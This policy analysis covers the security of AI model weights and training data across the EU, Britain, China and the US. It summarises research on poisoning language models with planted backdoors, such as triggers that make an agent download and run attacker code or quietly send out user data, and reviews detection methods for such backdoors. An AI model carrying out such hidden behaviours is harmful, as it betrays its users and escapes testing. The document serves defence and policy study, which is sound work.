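The European Union has the strongest binding rule. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models.

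The law doesn't define "adequate", so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance, and those that don't have to demonstrate compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.

Under the code's security chapter, each developer sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the developer's models can do now and will soon be able to do. The developer then needs measures to match. The code lists many, including:

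- a register of every device and place where copies of the weights exist
- encryption of the weights in storage and during transfer
- checks on employees who could get access
- independent reviews and simulated attacks

A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

The compulsory part of the goal resembles RAND's SL3, which should stop criminals and most insiders. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly already at or just below that level. The strictest binding rule may therefore require little more of them than they do now, unless the Commission decides they should "expect" state attackers.

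The Commission would have a good argument that the developers should have expected an attack by a state. The NSA, CISA and FBI have accused Chinese companies of copying both developers' models, Anthropic itself blamed the Chinese government for hackers who misused Claude, and the financial press has reported that state hackers could get into the developers' systems. The developers could reply that the code requires adequate rather than perfect protection, and that no one yet knows how to stop the strongest states.

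The code requires developers to plan for insider threats, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. Although Anthropic has other controls that would hinder such insiders, the Commission could reasonably ask how the exclusion is consistent with the code.

The code also exempts a model from its security chapter if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This is sensible in principle, but open models are only about three months behind closed ones, so the duty to protect a model's weights could end soon after its release. An average score would be a poor basis for the exemption, because a closed model might fall behind in general ability and still lead in hacking.

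The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. For a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. But enforcement may depend on the American government's cooperation. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed that government's permission to share Claude Mythos, according to people cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The dispute concerned access to the model, which a regulator doesn't need in order to inspect security records. But if the American government treats a model as a national secret, it might well object to a foreign regulator studying how the model is protected.

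### Britain

Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release by agreement with the developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, consider this a more institutionalised role than the American government's, though it is still voluntary. The institute tests what the models can do, so a model could pass even if its developer's network were easy to break into. The government also published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025.

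Most leading developers are American, so a British law would reach them mainly through their offices, data centres and sales in Britain. The institute's influence comes from the expertise it offers, and companies might share less with it if it could also fine them.

### China's rules and its view of the threat

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires companies that run networks to protect their data from leaks, theft and tampering, with stricter duties for more important systems, but it doesn't single out model weights. The United States has no general federal cybersecurity law like this.

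A new version of China's AI governance framework came out in September 2026. The guidance concentrates on AI agents and robots and lists "loss of control" as a core risk. Like the White House accord, it is not law and was prompted more by what AI systems might do than by the risk of theft.

Chinese officials worry about foreign spies. In an article that month, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, listed espionage and data leaks among his concerns. He also cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China or discuss China's own hacking operations.

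His ministry is thus both a protector of Chinese developers and, according to American prosecutors, a customer for stolen foreign data. The NSA has a similar double role, since it offers to help American developers defend themselves and also spies abroad. Both services therefore know a lot about how attackers work, but a developer may hesitate to show either one all of its own weaknesses.

Security laws have less to protect at Chinese developers that publish their weights. China's draft AI export controls of October 2026 cover what companies may deliberately supply to foreigners, so, like the American order on Claude, they would not prevent theft.

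### The case for requiring better security

Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official, thinks governments should require AI developers to do more. The best evidence for her view is that the leading companies voluntarily promised in 2023 to invest in protecting their model weights, but three years later two of the most important reportedly couldn't rely on their defences against an ordinary state operation.

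The companies may still have kept their promise to invest in security, because nobody defined how much investment was enough. Attackers have also improved since then, which is a reason for the promise to specify the kind of attacker a company must defend against. Otherwise, a company could meet it simply by spending more than last year.

A common rule requiring every American developer to make the same security improvements by the same date would also put careful companies at less of a disadvantage. When Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, its competitors could carry on with theirs. Companies could also point to the rule when investors asked why they were spending so much on security.

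The theft of a model can also harm people who have never dealt with its developer. A state that stole a model able to weaken encryption could read the messages of banks, ministries and ordinary people. Governments already require nuclear plant operators and airlines to protect the public from harms that those companies wouldn't fully pay for.

### The case for voluntary agreements

The administration's main argument is speed. Its AI Action Plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance", and officials believed that a hands-off policy would best help America win it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Chinese developers would not have to follow an American security law. If a mandate delayed American companies by six weeks, they would lose nearly half of the 93-day lead Raschka measured in December.

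The race is also a reason to improve security, because a theft can erase a lead overnight. Suppose a six-week delay would certainly shorten a 93-day lead by 42 days, and a theft would erase all of it. The delay is then worthwhile for a single model only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 45 percentage points. If the same improvements protect four models in a row, the required reduction falls to about 11 points for each. This calculation ignores every harm except the lost lead and assumes that delaying one model doesn't slow the next. It supports the administration's objection to hurried rules for a single release, but gives much less support to an objection to lasting improvements.

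A second argument is that laws go out of date. Within two years, RAND's 2024 cap on outgoing data looked far too high, because researchers had shown how much a thief might compress a model. A law that had copied the cap would now make models seem safer than they are, while a developer and the NSA could quickly agree on a new limit.

Companies may also speak more openly when what they admit can't lead to a fine. A developer that has found an intruder needs help quickly, and having lawyers check every sentence will delay it. Some laws address this by protecting what a company reports, but companies know that these protections have limits.

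The voluntary schemes also carry some pressure in practice. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out of the White House review may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other developers' strongest models. This is an incentive mainly for companies that want government business, and a future official could quietly change the terms.

The arguments about speed and ageing are strongest against laws that prescribe methods. A law could instead require large developers to withstand a specified class of attacker by a set date and let them choose how. The FRONTIER Act would let an official write such a rule and revise it every year. The government would still have to help with what a company can't do alone, such as checking job applicants against intelligence files. Otherwise, a developer could be fined for hiring a spy the government knew about but hadn't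 mentioned, which would be unfair.

### Rules that only some companies can read

Smaller developers complain instead about the unpublished review framework. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing where officials explained it. The framework applies to closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A company that doesn't know whether its models are covered can't plan for the review or the security that goes with it.

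The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. This spares their developers some work, but they fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry US officials, although a voluntary American review could hardly have included those.

People who otherwise disagree have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, argues that rules don't work if only the companies can see them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan wants to put a civilian agency in charge, one whose work people can see and question.

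Officials have good reasons to keep some details of the review secret. If they published the hacking tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and foreign services would learn what American agencies consider dangerous. Publishing the definitions, the steps of the review and the security conditions for submitted models would reveal much less. It would also let small companies prepare and let legislators see whether a model is safer during the 30 days than before.

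## Protecting models and training data from tampering

Protecting a model's weights does little to stop a state from tampering with the model through its training data. The state might want to spoil the model's answers on some subject, spread propaganda through it, or make it run malicious code on a customer's computer.

### Four ways in

The cheapest way to tamper with training data is to post text where developers' crawlers, programs that copy huge numbers of web pages, will find it. Some public datasets list only web addresses and leave users to download the pages, so an attacker can also buy a lapsed address from the list and put new text there. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite earlier research which concluded that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The attacker can delete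 or restore a page after the crawler has visited, and then only a developer that kept its own copy can find out what the model was trained on.

An attacker can also corrupt a dataset that the developer buys. A dishonest contractor, or someone who has broken into the supplier, could add a few hundred malicious examples to a batch of many thousands. Each one can look like normal work, and the developer's usual tests won't reveal the problem because they don't contain the trigger that activates the hidden behavior.

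A compromised software package used in training could add examples after the developer has checked the data, or replace the finished weights. The malicious versions of LiteLLM in 2026 were online for only minutes or hours. If a similar package had altered a training run, the change would have stayed in the model even if the package had been removed long before anyone investigated.

Finally, someone can alter the weights directly. An intruder needs write access to alter a closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight model, train it a little more and publish the result. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent altered in this way. The extra training used pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy carried a date in 2026 and an added command to send data out. When the date appears, the agent gives the user its usual reply and also sends the data.

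A model file whose weights have been tampered with looks normal even beside an earlier version, because legitimate training also changes a huge number of weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this kind of tampering from ordinary malware hidden in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file. Malware scanners are the first defence against hidden malware, but they aren't designed to find behaviour stored in the weights.

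### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed that an attacker can plant at least one kind of backdoor in a model without controlling a fixed share of its training data. Researchers had assumed that a fixed share, such as 0.1%, was necessary, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more text.

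The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document started with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

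The study measured success by perplexity, which rises as text gets harder to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%. At the old figure of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents. One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

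The researchers designed the backdoor to produce gibberish, which is at worst a nuisance, because they could measure it immediately after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into a product, and their largest model was far smaller than today's best. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also says the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

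Souly and colleagues also tested a more dangerous attack at a later stage of training. They trained a Meta model with 8 billion parameters on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Developers should therefore worry about small suppliers of post-training data as well as large ones.

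### Getting planted text past the filters

An attacker who posts 250 documents online can't assume that a model will be trained on them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would reach a training dataset. They inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages instead of posting them on real sites.

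In a sample of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comment sections. About 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that a comment attempted on a random page would reach the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments in.

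But an attacker can target pages that have comment sections, where the chance is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. If the crawler visited all those pages, roughly 6,300 comments would be enough, which a state could easily post. The main uncertainty is the filters, because Graf and colleagues used published ones and the leading developers keep theirs secret.

Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before they train on it. The rewriting removed the gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. Online advertisements were useless for poisoning because the crawlers' plain text doesn't include them.

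### Tests of more dangerous behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the most worrying result so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker can change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave each model clean post-training, including practice using the command line. They tested two triggers: a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of people who work at Anthropic or use its products. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the malicious command at least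 once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare symbols | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The attack's 92.7% success rate over 32 tries makes it look more reliable than it is in a single try. If all the prompts were equally vulnerable, each try would succeed about 8% of the time. That is still enough for an attacker, because a popular agent may encounter the trigger thousands of times a day.

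The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Testers would therefore find nothing wrong unless their tests happened to include the trigger.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some showed conversations in which an assistant ran the command, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine fix. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on the largest model when it used prose, compared with 3.2% when it used conversations. The prose documents are also harder to spot, which makes filtering a weaker defense.

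The attack needed far more than 250 documents. A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents, and placing that many would take roughly 13 million comments at Graf and colleagues' survival rates. With 2,500 documents and the rare-symbol trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not report results for the stronger file-path trigger at such low poisoning rates, so the minimum number of documents it needs is unknown.

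The two 2026 experiments also seem to conflict on how model size affects vulnerability. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that post-training removed more of the bias in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, compared with under 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

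The difference between the planted behaviors may explain this. Post-training covers many kinds of opinions, so it can correct a general bias, but it probably contains no examples that contradict a secret rule about file paths. All the models were small, though, and a test on a model as large as those companies sell would be much more informative.

### Russia's Pravda network

The best-documented attempt by a state-aligned group to reach AI models is the Pravda network, about 150 websites, unrelated to the newspaper, that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, traced the network in 2024 to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites get few human visitors, which led some researchers to suspect that they were meant for web crawlers.

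NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. NewsGuard also reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That is seven times the number of documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, so a propaganda operation can produce text on that scale.

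Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year, found much lower rates. Four popular chatbots repeated the false claims in about 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in about 8%. The references tended to appear where reliable coverage was scarce. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were using whatever sources were available, and saw little evidence that anyone had successfully manipulated them.

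The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard picked claims the network was already pushing, and some of its prompts were leading questions or requests to write propaganda. Its figure reasonably estimates what happens when someone asks about those claims in those ways, but not how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda.

Neither study shows that the network poisoned a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false claim may come from a search result rather than the model's training. If so, developers would need a better search filter, not a new model. Researchers could tell which source is responsible by turning off web search and asking the same questions of models trained before and after the network expanded.

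The network is also easy to filter out, because a developer can block its 150 websites in an afternoon. Comments spread across thousands of respectable sites would be much harder to remove, and an operation that used them well might never become widely known.

### Hidden behaviour in Chinese open-weight models

American politicians worry more about Chinese models than about Russian websites. On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the result of a seven-month inquiry into American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models.

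The inquiry found that American companies commonly use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American requests on one popular service went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside another product, so the final customer may not know where it came from.

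The committees present much less evidence of hidden behaviour. When the inquiry began, Moolenaar said that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", as quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. In their published finding, the committees warn more cautiously that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. The committees may have better evidence in the report's classified annex, which the public can't judge.

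Other tests have found differences in behaviour, though not a planted backdoor:

- CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek wrote more flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, according to FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The headline goes further than the finding, because flawed code is not necessarily deliberate.
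- CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in its task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That is a weakness anyone can exploit, so it is a poor sign of a secret backdoor.
- The consultancy Booz Allen asked models to build the same program for a generic user and for an American government agency. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder added about 130% more vulnerabilities for the agency.

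The Booz Allen result is the closest to a backdoor, because the model did worse when it was told who the customer was. But Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all the models, including the American one. Booz Allen also called its results a snapshot from a single experiment that did not show deliberate insertion. A useful follow-up would name many customers, such as the French government, an American bank and an invented country. A sharp increase in the vulnerability score for American agencies alone would be much more suspicious than a general decline in performance on official-sounding tasks.

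The committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This may be reasonable for the most sensitive uses even without proof of tampering, since nobody can currently rule out a backdoor. But it would not make the remaining models trustworthy, because American and Chinese developers alike could unknowingly train on the same poisoned web pages.

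### What the rules require

#### Section 1513 and Pentagon purchases

The broadest US rule is section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) lists data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. The rule applies to weights, source code, training data and development methods, the last of which most AI laws leave out.

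Protection has to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do. For the most capable systems, it should resemble the protection of the government's own national security systems. The Pentagon must then write the requirements into its purchasing rules for any company that develops, stores or hosts AI for it. It also has to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

Congress set no deadline for the framework. It required only a status report by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). That date has passed, as the Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* notes, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework or draft rule since. A companion provision called for a wider report on threats to the Pentagon's AI by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

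Section 1513 is supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. In July the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, suspended the programme's second phase, which would have required independent assessments of many contractors from November. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) explains that contractors must still assess themselves and report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

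The department reasonably objected to the cost, which could approach $600,000 for a small business. But a company can easily overlook tampering in its own assessment, because a poisoned model behaves normally. The Pentagon could exempt small suppliers and still require outside checks of the few companies that train its most capable models.

#### Civilian purchases and official guidance

Civilian agencies have moved faster. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has applied a new contract clause to many purchases of language models since 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that suppliers must give notice of changes to a model, security incidents and modifications by foreign governments. They are responsible even when another company controls the model. The clause should help with known changes, but suppliers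 can't report a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

The most practical official advice is the voluntary guidance on AI data security that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers poisoned web data, including poisoning through lapsed web addresses. The agencies advise developers to record where data came from, check that files haven't changed, and use digital signatures to approve revisions.

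#### Europe, Britain and China

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be accurate and secure. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. A European company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model must therefore consider for itself whether the model has been tampered with. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

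Under Britain's voluntary code, developers should publish cryptographic fingerprints of the models they share so that users can check their copies. China's technical requirements for generative AI call for providers to inspect their data sources and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. That rule may keep out a website full of banned material, but it would not stop poisoned data that makes up only 0.00016% of the content.

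### How to show that a model is clean

#### Records of where the data came from

A developer can keep a copy of every training document, along with its source and collection date. An auditor can then pick documents at random and ask the developer to trace them to their sources. The records also help after an attack, because the developer can find everything else that came from the same source as the tampered data.

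Provenance records show where a document came from, but not whether its content is malicious. Random inspection is also unlikely to catch small amounts of poison. If the 260 billion tokens in the largest 2025 experiment were divided into documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the poisoned documents.

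A better test is for the developer to plant harmless, secretly marked documents on websites it controls and count how many reach the training data. If most do, an attacker's documents could too.

#### Signed datasets and weights

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one weight in a model file changes the hash. A digital signature also proves that the holder of a secret key approved that hash. DoorDash told the House committees that it checks model files with hashes, which protects it from copies that someone altered in transit.

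The check can't detect anything that happened before the developer made the fingerprint, so a model that learned a backdoor during training will still pass. An intruder who steals the signing key can also defeat the check by signing a malicious file. In the second LiteLLM attack, the attacker similarly published the malicious version with the project's own key.

#### Reproducible training

A developer can save the model at regular points during training, along with the exact data and code used for each stretch. An auditor can then rerun some of those stretches and compare the results with the saved versions. This could reveal whether an intruder altered the weights or added data that isn't in the records.

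Repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the original, so auditors would have to repeat a sample of it. If an intruder altered one segment out of 1,000 and the auditor repeated 50, the chance of catching it would be 5%. Small differences in how thousands of chips add up numbers can also keep the results from matching exactly, so people could dispute what counts as a match. Repeating the training also won't detect poisoned data that was in the record from the start, because it will reproduce the same backdoor.

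#### Tests for backdoors

Testers can also search the finished model for backdoors. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, uses the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts the model to repeat pieces of its training data, searches the output for suspicious phrases, and checks whether each phrase changes the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

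Those are good results, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and says the scanner works less well when the backdoor's response varies, as it would if the backdoor made a model write insecure code. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a customer who rents a closed model can't use it.

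In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to compare detection methods. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually improving a guess never found it, only other phrases that broke the models' safeguards, which is a different problem. A simple method did better. It tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on about 150 prompts to see which one set off the bad behaviour.

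That success is less impressive because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, and a defender wouldn't know it. Testing 24,000 single tokens requires 3.6 million answers from the model, and testing every pair would require more than 86 billion. The tester also has to know what bad behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

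Newer methods examine a model's internals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that identifies phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger, even when those phrases don't activate the backdoor, which could at least tell an investigator where to look. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. But the models were tiny, and an attacker who knew about the method could train a model to evade it.

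A clean test result should lower an official's suspicion only somewhat. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, states that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors, and the published evidence supports this.

#### Limiting what a model can do

Customers can also guard against an undetected backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Their backdoor works only if the computer runs the command, so these measures could stop it even if nobody knows the trigger. DoorDash similarly treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

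This defense works less well against a coding model that quietly adds a security flaw to a program, since there is no strange command to block. Hu and colleagues did not test whether planted text can train a model to do that, and this may be the most important experiment still to run. Until someone runs it, an agency could have a model from a different developer review the code. But two models trained on the same poisoned pages could miss the same flaws, so for the most sensitive software the agency would still need people who can read the code themselves.

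## Public money and government protection programmes

The main American agencies involved publish no separate figure for protecting AI developers from foreign spies. Governments do announce large sums for "AI security", but most of that money pays for something else. To judge a sum, it helps to ask which of three things it buys:

- **Protecting AI developers**, for example by warning a company about hackers, helping to vet its staff or building secure data centres for its models.
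- **Testing models**, to learn what they can do and how they might fail.
- **Using AI to defend other systems**, for example by finding flaws in the software of banks and water companies.

Only spending on protecting developers makes a model harder to steal, although testing can show which models need the most protection.

Government programmes for AI cybersecurity or technology protection do not necessarily secure AI developers' own systems. The US Treasury's new "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", Gold Eagle, brings companies and infrastructure operators together with government agencies to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). It could succeed at this without making any developer's model weights safer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies,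 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security to protect advanced technologies from foreign adversaries, but the bureau mainly controls exports, such as chips, and does not guard anyone's network.

### Requests, permissions and actual money

An American budget figure can be a request from the president, an authorisation or an appropriation. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme, often with a suggested sum, but an agency generally can't spend money until Congress appropriates it.

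Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026 before Congress had passed any of its regular spending bills for the year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law keeps funding largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. The 2027 figures below are therefore proposals.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. For 2027 the administration requested $2.487 billion for CISA, the US cyber defence agency. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) gives three earlier figures to compare it with.

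| Baseline | CISA's budget | Change in the 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2025 | $2.873 billion | Down 13.4% |
| Requested for 2026 | $2.378 billion | Up 4.6% |
| Enacted for 2026 | $2.605 billion | Down 4.5% |

So politicians could truthfully call the request either an increase or a deep cut. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* reports two more figures from the administration's own documents, cuts of $707 million and $361 million. The figures probably differ because the administration wrote the request before Congress had settled the 2026 budget. Compared with the enacted 2026 figure, which is now the best baseline, the request is a cut of about $118 million.

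CISA's staff fell by about a third, from 3,395 in September 2024 to 2,285 in March 2026. The 2027 budget request would cut 867 posts but leave 2,865, which is 580 more than the number of staff in March. That would leave room for the department's plan to rebuild parts of CISA, which Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, described to Congress, according to GovCIO's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

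The proposed budget would leave far fewer staff for the work that would matter most to an AI developer. MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs* reports that the administration wants to cut 120 of the 145 posts in the division that runs CISA's voluntary partnerships and information sharing. The White House says its budget returns CISA to its original mission of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure. That aim is reasonable, but private companies own much of what CISA is supposed to protect, and it is hard to see how the agency would help them with so few staff to talk to them.

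CISA has already scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). An AI company asking for help would compete with power grid and water system operators for a smaller staff's time.

### The published sums

The table sorts the main sums by purpose. Years are American fiscal years unless the row is about another country.

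| Programme | Sum | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | $2.605 billion | Enacted for 2026 | Mostly defending government networks and infrastructure; no separate sum for AI developers |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million | Enacted for 2026 | Mostly testing models |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Classified | Unknown | Partly protecting developers |
| FBI | $11.5 billion | Senate proposal for 2027 | Includes counterintelligence, with no separate sum |
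| Pentagon's AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Requested for 2027 | Government use of AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nearly $60 million, estimated from CAISI's budget | 2026 | Mostly testing models |
| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million | Initial sum announced in 2024 | Research on AI and national security |
| EU, Japan and South Korea | No separate public sum apparent | | |

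#### CAISI

CAISI is a small programme, but its funding can be described with several impressive figures. The instructions accompanying the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside at least $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

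Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. An earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered $100 million a year for three years, which Cybersecurity Dive reported as a $300 million budget. Of these figures, CAISI has received only the $10 million.

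A bigger budget would help CAISI hire, since the people it needs can earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. But it might not give CAISI more influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre played only a peripheral part in the decision to restrict foreign access to Claude in June, and that neither the government nor the developers have to act on its findings.

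#### The NSA and the FBI

The NSA is probably the American agency best placed to tell a developer how a foreign intelligence service would attack it. TheBlaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration* reports that the NSA's AI Security Center, announced in 2023, is part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask what the centre spends, but everyone else has to rely on what it publishes and what companies say about its help.

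The FBI protects developers by investigating foreign spies in the United States. The Senate committee lists counterintelligence among the uses of the bureau's $11.5 billion, along with work against gangs, fraud, child predators and terrorism, but doesn't divide up the total. The House proposal is $11.4 billion, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats say is $746 million above the 2026 level and $1.1 billion below the request. These totals don't show what will happen to the agents who work on AI theft.

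#### Other countries

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, which would put its budget a little under $60 million. The institute has closer ties than CAISI to its country's security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, but its money mostly pays for testing. A British developer under attack would more naturally turn to the centre for help, but the centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Britain publishes only a combined budget for its intelligence agencies.

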